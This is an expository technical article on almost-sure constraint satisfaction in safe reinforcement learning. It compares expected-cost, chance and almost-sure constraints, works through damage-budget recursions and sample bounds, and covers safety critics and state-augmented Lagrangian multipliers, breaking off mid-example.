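# Almost-sure constraint satisfaction in safe reinforcement learning and its theoretical limits

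## What it means to satisfy a constraint almost surely

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains a decision-making system by trial and error to choose actions that increase a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a numerical cost, which measures harm such as a collision, a breach of a speed limit or an overloaded power line, and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward while keeping the cost within a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among the applications of safe reinforcement learning, along with the tuning of large language models, where the cost can measure toxic or discriminatory text.

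Most methods enforce the limit only on average over many runs, which is too weak for some tasks. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) gives the examples of landing an aircraft, where success with probability 0.99 may not be enough, and of a self-driving car that stays in its lane "on average". Sootla and colleagues are among a smaller group of researchers who want the limit to hold almost surely, which in probability theory means with probability one. Exceptions may still exist, but their total probability is zero. A fair coin tossed forever could in principle come up heads every time, but that sequence has probability zero, so the coin almost surely shows tails eventually. The phrase has a meaning only relative to a stated probability model, so the value of an almost-sure guarantee depends heavily on how well the model fits the system.

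### Decisions one step at a time

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the system is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ maps the available information to an action or a distribution over actions. A stationary policy uses only the current state.

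*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a very small MDP with one decision state and two actions. "Left" earns a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, while "right" earns nothing and ends the run.

The usual aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let $V^*(s)$ stand for the best achievable expected sum from state $s$ onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

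$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The value of a state is the highest sum, over the available actions, of the one-step reward and the discounted value of the next state. In the left/right problem the equation is $V^* = \max(1 + \gamma V^*,\, 0)$, so $V^* = 1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the value is 10, and the best policy is to go left forever.

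Almost every reinforcement learning algorithm relies on this equation because it turns a search over whole plans into a sequence of one-step choices. Sootla and colleagues point out that, under mild assumptions, the equation also implies that the best policy needs only the current state as input. This may no longer hold once a safety limit is added.

### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained MDP has a safety cost $c(s,a)$ in addition to the reward, and a limit on that cost. In the left/right problem, each "left" now also causes one unit of damage. The cost is never negative, so once a run exceeds the limit, later steps cannot bring its total back under. A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint. Some problems have no feasible policy, such as when every available action might cause damage and the limit is zero.

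The total cost of one run is $C = \sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)$, where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs (1 for a plain sum). The safety budget $d$ is the maximum allowed value of $C$. Staying within this budget can mean several things.

By far the most common reading is the expected-cost constraint,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d.$$

Constraints on expected cost are popular because an expected sum of costs has the same form as an expected sum of rewards. An algorithm can therefore subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and still use the Bellman equation. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, add that when the transition probabilities are known, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

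A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still exceed that limit in individual runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a budget of 25 and a policy that incurs zero cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. The average is 10, well within the budget, but one run in ten incurs four times the budget. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the related point that low costs early in a run can offset high expected costs later, so a policy may satisfy the overall limit and still behave unacceptably after certain histories.

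Researchers often measure conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. Tetteh and Fleming computed it for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and got values 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. I would not attribute these overruns entirely to constraining only the average, since all but one of the reported results also exceeded the average limit.

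The exception came from constrained policy optimization, a widely used method that builds the limit into each update of the policy. On one of the tasks its average cost was 19, under the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its runs had an average cost of 139. It also earned only about a ninth as much reward as the best of the other algorithms.

A chance constraint limits the bad runs directly:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C \le d) \ge 1-\delta,$$

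where $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of a violation. Lu and Yi explain why fewer people use it. The probability depends on the whole course of a run and does not split into a sum over steps, and the set of policies that satisfy it is generally nonconvex, an awkward shape for standard optimisers.

A tight enough limit on the average cost guarantees that a chance constraint holds. For a total cost $C$ that is never negative, Markov's inequality gives $\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \mathbb{E}[C]/d$, so keeping the average at or below $\delta d$ keeps the probability of exceeding $d$ at or below $\delta$, though usually with a large loss of reward. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a suitable expected-cost limit can imply a limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe region, but that the two are not equivalent.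 A chance constraint, in turn, implies little about the average, because with $\delta = 0.01$, one run in a hundred can have an arbitrarily large total cost.

Set $\delta$ to zero and the result is the almost-sure cumulative constraint:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C \le d) = 1.$$

The almost-sure constraint is the strictest of the three limits on the total cost, and it implies the other two. It is equivalent to the expected-cost constraint when the budget is zero, because a nonnegative total with mean zero must be zero with probability one. For any positive budget, a policy can satisfy the expected-cost constraint and still exceed the budget with positive probability.

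The remaining version drops the running total and limits every step:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t,$$

with $\xi$ the threshold for a single step. It suits harms that do not add up. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. One mistake ends the task, and a good record beforehand is no use. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the same requirement in terms of the highest cost in a run, which must stay below a threshold with probability one.

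Limiting the total cost and limiting the cost of each step can permit very different behavior. In the left/right problem, a per-step threshold of 1 permits unlimited damage and a threshold of 0 forbids "left" altogether, so neither is equivalent to a limit of five in total. However, Wachi and colleagues prove that a cumulative limit can be written as a per-step limit with a changing threshold, where the cost of each step must not exceed the remaining budget (rescaled if there is discounting). Several almost-sure methods rely on this result.

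### A damage budget of five

Suppose first that the left/right system may take at most 5 units of damage on average. Every stationary policy here goes left with some fixed probability $p$ at each step, so the expected number of lefts before the run ends is $p/(1-p)$. Setting that equal to 5 gives $p = 5/6$, and the expected reward is also 5.

A run exceeds the budget if it begins with six lefts in a row, which happens with probability $(5/6)^6$, about 33%. One run in six ends immediately with no reward, and about 13% take more than ten units of damage.

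A policy that counts its moves can go left five times and then right, so every run ends with exactly 5 damage and 5 reward. The policy that overshoots in a third of runs has the same expected reward and also satisfies the expected-damage limit, so that limit is no reason to prefer the counting policy.

| Policy | Average reward | Runs with more than 5 damage |
|---|---|---|
| Left with probability 5/6 | 5 | 33% |
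| Left with probability 0.464 | 0.87 | 1% |
| Always right | 0 | 0% |
| Left five times, then right | 5 | 0% |

The second row shows the best stationary policy under a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.01$. It gives up more than four fifths of the reward and still exceeds the limit in one run in a hundred. A stationary policy can satisfy the limit almost surely only by going right every time, which earns nothing, so policies for this kind of constraint need some memory of past damage.

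Wachi and colleagues remark that almost-sure constraints usually lower the reward because they are stricter. Here, a policy loses all of its reward under the almost-sure constraint unless it can keep count, in which case it loses none.

Castellano and colleagues also try a noisier version, in which "left" always earns its reward but causes damage only 60% of the time. The best stationary policy under the average limit now goes left more often, with probability $5/5.6$, or about 0.89. The distribution of damage is unchanged, and so is the 33%. The counting policy goes left until damage has occurred five times. It never exceeds the budget and earns at least 5 in every run, and its average reward again equals the stationary policy's, about 8.3.

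### One in a million, a million times

Why insist on probability one, when one could ask for a very small $\delta$? Part of the answer is that small probabilities per step add up. Take a system that violates its limit with probability one in a million at each step, independently of the other steps. Over a million steps the probability of no violation is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37,$$

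so the probability of at least one is about 63%. A robot controller that acts a hundred times a second gets through a million steps in under three hours.

For a run of known length, a designer can bound the total risk by limiting the risk at each step. The probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step (Boole's inequality), so a limit of one in a hundred million per step keeps the total risk over a million steps to at most 1%. If the run has no fixed end, any constant risk per step, however small, makes a violation almost certain in the long run. But if the constraint holds with probability one at each step, it holds with probability one at all of them together, even over infinitely many steps.

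An almost-sure constraint is so strict that there may be no policy that satisfies it. Whether one exists depends partly on the support, which is the set of outcomes possible under the model. Engineers often model random pushes on a system with a Gaussian distribution, which gives arbitrarily large pushes a tiny but nonzero probability. If such pushes act directly on a robot's position, no policy can keep the robot inside a bounded area with probability one. If the model limits the size of the pushes, a feasible policy may exist, even though the physical robot is the same.

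### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use the word "guarantee" for quite different things. Four questions help to tell them apart.

1. *Does it hold for the exact optimum?* Many theorems concern the perfect solution of a mathematical problem. Sootla and colleagues, for instance, start from a problem that charges an infinite cost once the safety budget has run out, so that any policy with a finite expected cost must stay within budget almost surely. Infinite numbers are awkward to compute with, so their algorithm charges a large finite penalty instead, and they state that this solves the original problem only approximately.

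2. *Does it hold for the learned policy?* Training stops after finite data and finite computation, and what comes out is rarely the optimum. Lu and Yi do prove a theorem about the policy that their algorithm returns: with probability at least $1-\zeta$, it satisfies the chance constraint. Two separate risks appear in that sentence. $\zeta$ is the risk that the training data mislead the algorithm, and $\delta$ is the risk that a run of a perfectly good policy goes wrong. The theorem also needs finitely many states and actions, a simulator that can sample from any of them on request, a known cap on how many states can follow each action, and a planner that solves a hard optimisation problem. Few robots come with all of that. Mestres and colleagues, who trained a humanoid robot and a small drone, acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet some assumptions of their own theory.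 And in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, several of the best-known algorithms for expected-cost constraints have no theoretical safety guarantee listed at all.

3. *Does it hold during training?* Zhao and colleagues separate methods that are safe once training has converged from methods that are safe throughout. In a simulator the difference hardly matters; on hardware, every violation along the way is a real one. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove safety at every training episode, with high probability, but the constraint in question is on expected cost, so single episodes may still exceed the budget. Mestres and colleagues have a bound that covers $K$ successive policy updates with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the allowance for one update. With $\bar\delta = 0.001$, the bound is empty after a thousand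 updates unless each one uses more data. It is the one-in-a-million problem again, in the training loop.

4. *Does it hold against inputs outside the probability model?* Go back to the policy that counts to five. Its guarantee assumes that one "left" causes at most one unit of damage and that the counter registers it. If a worn part causes two units on the fifth "left", the run ends at six. If a sensor misses one, the policy goes left once too often. The theorem remains true, but of a different system. An adversary who picks the disturbances or falsifies the readings need not respect the model's probabilities either, and a worst-case guarantee, which covers every sequence in some stated set, is therefore a separate thing from a probability-one guarantee. Assumptions of some kind are unavoidable: as Vignola and colleagues observe, nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something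 about how the unknown system behaves.

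## Learning the smallest safe damage budget in a finite problem

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, one can work out exactly which policies satisfy an almost-sure constraint. Agustin Castellano, Juan Andrés Bazerque, Hancheng Min and Enrique Mallada developed a method for this in a series of papers beginning in 2020. The method produces a table that gives, for each state and action, the smallest remaining damage budget with which that action is safe. An algorithm can learn the table from fairly few samples, but only under an assumption about rare events that the samples cannot confirm.

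### Ruling out all damage

*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), the first paper in the series, sets the damage budget to zero. It gives each transition a damage signal $D$, which is 1 if the transition breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. A feasible policy keeps $D$ at 0 forever, with probability one. The paper enforces this requirement by, in effect, adding $\log(1-D)$ to the reward at each step. This term is 0 for a safe step and $-\infty$ for a damaging one. Any policy with a positive probability of damage therefore has an expected total of $-\infty$, which no finite reward can offset.

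The safety terms can also stand alone. Let $B^*(s,a)$ be the best achievable expected sum of the $\log(1-D)$ terms after action $a$ in state $s$. It has only two possible values: 0 if some policy avoids damage from then on with probability one, and $-\infty$ if every policy risks it. Castellano and colleagues call $B^*$ a barrier function, and it satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

$$B^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log(1-D) + \max_{a'} B^*(s',a')\Big].$$

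The reward does not appear in this equation, so an algorithm can find the safe actions before or during its search for high reward, and restrict that search to them.

Their learning rule starts with a table of zeros, which treats every action as safe. After each transition, the algorithm adds two terms to the entry for $(s,a)$: $\log(1-d)$, where $d$ is the observed damage, and the highest entry of the next state. The entry becomes $-\infty$ permanently after one damage event or one transition into a state where every action already has $-\infty$. If the damage signal is accurate, the algorithm never rules out a safe action, because a safe action never leads to either event. Its only error is to leave an unsafe action at zero until a sample shows that the action is unsafe.

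Castellano and colleagues tested the rule in a small simulated maze where hitting a wall counts as damage. They trained 1,000 agents with the barrier and 1,000 with ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. Both groups learned to reach the goal at about the same speed. The barrier agents' total wall hits levelled off, while the ordinary agents kept hitting walls even though each hit carried a reward of minus infinity. The ordinary agents took a random action about one step in ten, including actions they had already found harmful. The barrier agents also had to hit walls to learn where they were, but they explored only among actions they had not ruled out.

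How much damage does this kind of learning take? An action that causes damage with probability $q$ needs $1/q$ tries on average before the first damage event. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, extend this to a whole MDP. They prove that the expected number of samples before the algorithm has found every unsafe state-action pair is at most

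$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big).$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\rho$ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, and $L$ is the lag, the longest one may have to wait between an unsafe action and the damage it can lead to. For 100 states, 4 actions, $\rho = 0.01$ and a lag of 4, the bound is about 1.2 million samples. The same expression bounds the expected number of unsafe actions during training. Some damage is unavoidable because the algorithm starts without a model.

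Zero tolerance speeds up the search. The same article considers a row of slot machines, some of which cause damage. If no damage is acceptable, one event is enough to reject a machine, so a machine that causes damage a tenth of the time is rejected after ten pulls on average. If the designer accepts damage in up to 10% of pulls, one event is only weak evidence against a machine, and the algorithm needs a statistical test. With a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of rejecting a good machine, the article's bound on the expected number of pulls is about 146.

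They also trained a simulated robot to cross a square room with an obstacle in the middle. With a barrier learned beforehand, the robot reached the goal in all 100 test runs, compared with 49 for ordinary Q-learning after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. This comparison favours the barrier because learning it had already taken two million episodes. The theorem about finite MDPs does not strictly apply here, since the robot moves continuously while the table divides the room into 21 × 21 positions and 8 headings.

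### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

With a positive budget $\Delta$, a policy needs memory. In the left/right problem, for example, the only feasible stationary policy never goes left. Castellano and colleagues propose augmenting the state with a counter $k$, the damage still allowed, which starts at $\Delta$ and falls by 1 with each damage event. They also define a new damage signal, which is 1 only when damage occurs with $k = 0$. This turns the problem with a budget of $\Delta$ into one with a budget of zero on the larger state $(s,k)$.

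The counter depends only on the history of the run, so each history-dependent policy in the original problem corresponds to one in the augmented problem with the same expected reward and feasibility. In the augmented problem, zero damage with probability one is equivalent to zero expected damage. This is an ordinary expected-cost constraint, and the classical theory of constrained MDPs shows that stationary policies suffice for such constraints. A policy that depends only on $(s,k)$ can therefore achieve as much expected reward as one that depends on the entire history. The argument assumes that every run eventually ends, whatever the policy.

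The drawback is a larger table. With 100 states, 4 actions and a budget of 5, the barrier $B^*(s,k,a)$ has 2,400 entries instead of 400. However, most of these entries are redundant. An action that is safe with 3 units left is also safe with 4, so for each state and action there is a single threshold:

$$k^*(s,a) = \min\{k : B^*(s,k,a) = 0\},$$

with $k^* = \infty$ if no finite budget is enough. A policy on the augmented state is feasible exactly when it never takes an action with $k^*(s,a) > k$. One table of 400 numbers therefore describes the feasible policies for every budget at once.

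### Computing the minimal budget by hand

Suppose the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. It may land in any state $s'$ that has positive probability. From there, a policy can choose the action with the lowest requirement, which is $\min_{a'} k^*(s',a')$. If the transition to $s'$ can cause damage, the policy needs one more unit to cover it. A budget that falls short for even one possible $s'$ will run out with positive probability, while a budget that covers the most demanding $s'$ covers them all. This gives the recursion:

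$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s' :\, P(s' \mid s,a) > 0} \Big[\, \mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a') \Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_d$ is 1 if damage is possible on that transition and 0 if it is not.

A robot starts at point A and has to reach an exit. The short route leads to the exit with probability 0.99 and into a ditch with probability 0.01, without damage either way. The long route always causes one unit of damage and leads to rough ground. From there, the robot reaches the exit, with a 10% chance of one more unit of damage. In the ditch, the robot tries to climb out. Each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding without damage. Otherwise, the robot falls back and takes one unit of damage.

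The computation starts with every entry at 0 and applies the recursion in rounds, each using the previous round's entries. The exit's entry stays at 0.

| Round | A, short route | A, long route | Rough ground | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Limit | ∞ | 2 | 1 | ∞ |

In round 2, for example, the entry for the short route is the larger of 0 (the exit) and 1 (the ditch). The ditch's entry grows by 1 every round because the robot can fall back any number of times. No finite budget is enough for the ditch, and so none is enough for the short route. The long route requires a budget of 2, so the problem has no feasible policy with a budget of 1.

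The short route causes 0.01 units of damage on average, and the long route causes 1.1. The short route exceeds a budget of 2 in only about one run in 800, so it would easily satisfy an expected-cost constraint or a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.01$. The almost-sure constraint excludes the short route but permits the long one, which causes 110 times as much damage on average. Whether that is sensible depends on how much worse a third unit of damage is than the first two.

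Starting from zero matters because the recursion has many solutions. Adding 3 to every entry of one solution, including the exit, gives another. Castellano and colleagues prove that the iteration from zero converges to the smallest solution, $k^*$, which is the right one. The entries never exceed $k^*$ because they start at or below it and the update preserves that order. They also cannot converge to anything smaller. If a policy always picks the lowest entry in the limiting table, that entry falls by at least 1 with every unit of damage, and it cannot fall below 0. The total damage is therefore at most the starting entry, so a budget of that size is enough.

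A program can cap each entry at $\Delta + 1$, because any entry above the budget is disqualified. It should keep updating the table until the entries stop changing. After round 1, the short route still has a 0, and a policy based on that table would take that route.

The method also depends on damage coming in whole units, because with real-valued costs the running total can take a vast number of values. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) credits McMahan and Zhu (2024) with hardness results for almost-sure limits at every step, along with approximation methods. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) keeps a related problem manageable by replacing the range of possible budgets with $2H/\epsilon$ points, where $H$ is the length of a run and $\epsilon$ the accuracy. Rounding costs down can violate an almost-sure limit, because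 the true total may exceed the budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a close relative of $k^*$ for fixed datasets, defining a set of persistently safe states for each remaining budget.

### Learning which transitions are possible

The recursion uses the transition probabilities only to determine which transitions are possible. The table above would be the same if the ditch had probability 0.4 or one in a billion. An algorithm therefore does not need accurate probability estimates. It needs only a list of the possible transitions and of those that can cause damage, and it can add a transition to the list after observing it once.

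Castellano and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample from any state-action pair. Their algorithm draws $N$ samples from each pair, lists every combination of next state and damage it observes, and runs the iteration on that list. They also assume a known lower bound $\mu > 0$ on the nonzero transition probabilities.

The sample bound then takes three lines. The probability of missing one particular transition in $N$ samples is at most $(1-\mu)^N \le e^{-\mu N}$. There are at most $2|S|^2|A|$ combinations of state, action, next state and damage, so the probability of missing any of them is at most $2|S|^2|A|\,e^{-\mu N}$. This is no greater than $\delta$ if

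$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu} \log \frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}.$$

In this formula $\delta$ is the risk that the samples are incomplete, not the tolerated probability of a violation. For 100 states, 4 actions and $\mu = \delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 1,590 samples per state-action pair, or 636,000 in total. Reducing $\delta$ to one in a million adds only about 920 samples per pair. Rarer events require far more samples. With $\mu = 0.00001$ and $\delta$ still at 0.01, the total rises to about 636 million.

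Castellano and colleagues point out that learning a near-optimal policy takes far more data, since the standard bound grows with $1/\big((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2\big)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ alone is a million. The comparison is fair but limited, because the table of minimal budgets only identifies the feasible policies. Finding a good one among them is still an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, on a smaller set of states and actions.

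Bounds for expected-cost constraints also contain a problem-dependent constant. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove that, with high probability, their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with zero violation after a number of episodes that grows with $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ measures the size of the feasible region. Their theorem guarantees zero violation only for the average cost.

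If $\mu$ is set too high, the learned table can be unsafe. Suppose the designer of the 100-state system assumes $\mu = 0.01$, but one transition has a probability of 0.00001. The probability that all 1,590 samples miss it is $(1-0.00001)^{1590}$, about 98%. If that transition were the robot's fall into the ditch, the learned table would give the short route a minimal budget of 0 instead of infinity. The policy could then take the short route even with no budget left, and the data would not show the error.

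### Why finite data cannot certify a zero

More samples would reveal this transition, but no fixed number of samples reveals all such transitions. Two nearly identical MDPs, $M_0$ and $M_q$, prove this. Both have one decision, a budget of zero and two actions. "Go" earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, while "stop" ends it with no reward. "Go" never causes damage in $M_0$ but causes damage with probability $q > 0$ in $M_q$, so its minimal budget is 0 in $M_0$ and 1 in $M_q$.

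Now take any procedure that tries "go" $N$ times and then either certifies it as free of risk or declines to. In $M_0$ the data always consist of $N$ trials without damage. Let $c$ be the probability that the procedure certifies "go" on the basis of such data. In $M_q$, exactly the same data occur with probability $(1-q)^N$, so the procedure wrongly certifies "go" with probability at least

$$c\,(1-q)^N.$$

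For any fixed $N$, this approaches $c$ as $q$ goes to zero. If the procedure must make this error with probability at most $\delta$ in every $M_q$, then $c$ can be at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the procedure could certify a perfectly safe action at most 1% of the time, which makes it useless.

A flexible stopping rule does not help. If the procedure eventually stops in $M_0$, then for some $n$ it stops within $n$ trials in nearly all cases, and the same argument applies with $n$ in place of $N$.

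Knowing $\mu$ removes the difficulty because it rules out every $q$ between 0 and $\mu$. For this single action, about 460 trials without damage are then enough to conclude that $q = 0$ when $\mu = \delta = 0.01$. If $\mu$ is unknown, trials without damage support only a chance constraint. After 1,590 such trials, one can say with 99% confidence that the damage probability is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero.

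This is consistent with the earlier theorem that the barrier algorithm finds every unsafe action in finite expected time. The algorithm does not need $\rho$ as an input, but without a bound on $\rho$, no one can ever tell that the search is over.

The guarantee for the learned table therefore depends on $\mu$ being correct. If it is, then with confidence at least $1-\delta$ the table is exact and policies that respect it stay within budget with probability one. In a board game or a piece of software, the rules may supply $\mu$. For a physical robot, $\mu$ is usually a guess about the same rare events that an almost-sure constraint is supposed to cover. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, a 2025 method avoids this problem by assuming known safety dynamics, and then guarantees safety without losing the constrained optimum.

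### From tables to neural networks

Deterministic systems have no such problem, because every possible transition has probability 1 and a single trial reveals it. Their difficulty is the number of states. A pendulum, for example, has a continuum of angles and speeds, which no table can list.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study this case. A safety critic is a function that predicts whether an action leads to failure. Theirs has the value $b^*(s,a) = 0$ if the system can avoid a set of failure states forever after action $a$, and 1 if it cannot. With $i(s) = 1$ for failure states and 0 for all others, it satisfies

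$$b^*(s,a) = i(s) + \big(1-i(s)\big)\min_{a'} b^*(s',a').$$

An action is unsafe if the current state is a failure or if every action in the next state is unsafe. This is essentially the test for $k^* = 0$, except that there is only one possible next state, so no maximum over next states is needed.

The equation has no discount factor, which complicates learning. An ordinary discounted Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions to at most $\gamma$ times its size, so repeated updates converge to the same solution from any starting point. The undiscounted safety update is not a contraction, and the equation can have many solutions.

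A common remedy, due to Fisac and colleagues (2019), is to add a discount factor anyway. As *λ-Reachability* (2026) presents it, the value of a state under a fixed policy becomes

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \max\{\ell(x),\, V(x')\},$$

where $\ell$ measures danger and $x'$ is the next state. The solution is now unique, but it matches the true safety value only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

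For example, let $\ell$ be $-1$ in ordinary states and $+1$ in failure states, which the system never leaves, so that a positive value should mean failure is ahead. A state $n$ steps before certain failure has value $2\gamma^n - 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is negative when failure is 69 or more steps away, so the state appears safe even though failure is certain.

Castellano and colleagues keep the undiscounted equation and characterise all its solutions. One solution is useless because it marks every action in every state as unsafe. In every other solution, the states with at least one action marked 0 form a set in which the system can stay forever without failure. This is because if $b(s,a) = 0$, then $s$ is not a failure state and the next state also has an action marked 0. The system can take that action, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

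A solution may still be too cautious. If a system has two safe regions with no path between them, one solution marks both as safe and others mark only one. But no solution marks a doomed state as safe, an error that discounting can introduce.

For the pendulum, they replace the table with a neural network. They give it some known safe states near the upright position, partly because they found that this helps keep the network from converging to the useless solution. The system then collects transitions using actions that the network classifies as safe, computes a label for each from the right-hand side of the equation, and trains the network until it reproduces every label. It recomputes the labels and repeats until the network's outputs match the recomputed labels on all of the stored data.

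Over five training runs, this method caused fewer falls than a discounted safety critic. The paper reports a perfect safety rate after training in its text, but an "almost perfect" one in a figure caption. The discounted critic reached 100% only with a stricter threshold, which made its actions less varied. I doubt the discount itself explains much of the gap, because with $\gamma = 0.9999$ and episodes of at most 200 steps, it amounts to only about 2%. The two methods also explored differently during training.

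The network loses the exact solution's guarantee. The proof requires the equation to hold at every state in a chain, but training checks it only at the stored transitions. At a state between them, the network may assign 0 to an action that leads to a state with no safe action, and the proof then no longer applies. More data narrow the gaps between samples but cannot close them in a continuous space. Ruling out errors there would require a further assumption, such as a limit on how sharply the dynamics change between neighbouring states. The theorem also covers only deterministic dynamics, so it does not apply if random gusts of wind hit the pendulum.

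More recent work has returned to discounting in less harmful forms. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a policy the value $\beta^n$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, if it reaches a known safe base after $n$ steps without a violation, and zero if it never does. Discounting lowers the value of a late arrival but never to zero, so the same states have positive value with or without it. In a deterministic system, the value is therefore positive exactly when the policy reaches the base safely. With random transitions, a positive value means only that safe arrival is possible, which is much weaker than safe arrival with probability one.

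Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, learn the safety value and the task value together, without knowing a safe set in advance. They analyse convergence for finite tables and report "near-zero safety violations" with neural networks on simulated control tasks. Their safety value averages over random next states, whereas the recursion for $k^*$ takes the worst possible one. If an action leads to a permanently safe state with margin $+1$ in 99% of cases and to permanent failure with margin $-1$ in the rest, the average is $0.98$, so the action has a positive safety value despite a 1% chance of failure.

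## Long-run average constraints and multipliers in the state

Most methods in safe reinforcement learning penalize the safety cost with a weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust the weight until the average cost meets the limit. They do not try to identify the safe actions. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method is the most widely used way to combine reinforcement learning with constraints.

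For a total reward $R$ and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost, the algorithm works with the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The primal-dual method alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to increase the Lagrangian $L$, which for a fixed $\lambda$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The other raises $\lambda$ when the measured cost is above $d$ and lowers it when the cost is below $d$, keeping $\lambda$ nonnegative.

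A fixed multiplier may not be enough to find the right policy, even if its value is correct. In the left/right problem, each "left" has a net reward of $1-\lambda$. The best policy goes left forever if $\lambda$ is below 1 and goes right immediately if $\lambda$ is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy has a net total of zero, so maximizing the penalized reward doesn't single out the policy that goes left with probability 5/6, which meets the average limit of 5.

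### Updating the multiplier during execution

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difficulty is common. With the right multipliers, the maximum of the Lagrangian equals the best reward achievable under the constraints, and every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian. But other policies may maximise it too, including some that violate the constraints. This happens whenever the constrained problem requires random choices, because maximising the Lagrangian is an unconstrained MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

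They solve this by giving the multipliers to the policy as part of its state and continuing to update them after training. They consider a continuing task with a main reward $r_0$ and several other rewards $r_i$, each of which must reach a long-run average of at least $c_i$ per step. A limit on cost fits this form if $r_i$ is minus the cost.

During training, the algorithm samples many values of the multipliers and trains one policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ to maximise the weighted reward

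$$r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(r_i - c_i)$$

for each of them. During execution, the multipliers start at zero. The system runs the policy for $T_0$ steps, computes the average $\bar r_i$ of each reward over those steps, and then updates

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \big[\lambda_i - \eta\,(\bar r_i - c_i)\big]_+,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces a negative number with zero. A multiplier rises when its reward falls short of the requirement and falls when there is a surplus. The trained network stays the same, but its input changes, and so does its behaviour.

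A robot guards two doors, A and B. At each step it stands at one of them, and it can switch between steps. It must spend at least 60% of its time at A and at least 30% at B, and it has no other reward. The weighted reward is higher at A if $\lambda_A > \lambda_B$ and higher at B if $\lambda_B > \lambda_A$.

No fixed pair of multipliers solves this problem. If one multiplier is larger, the robot stays at the corresponding door forever. If they are equal, every policy is optimal. Choosing A with probability 0.65 at each step would meet both requirements, but it then earns the same weighted reward as never visiting B.

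Now let the multipliers update after every step, with $\eta = 1$ and ties going to A.

| Step | Door | $\lambda_A$ afterwards | $\lambda_B$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | B | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0.2 | 0.3 |
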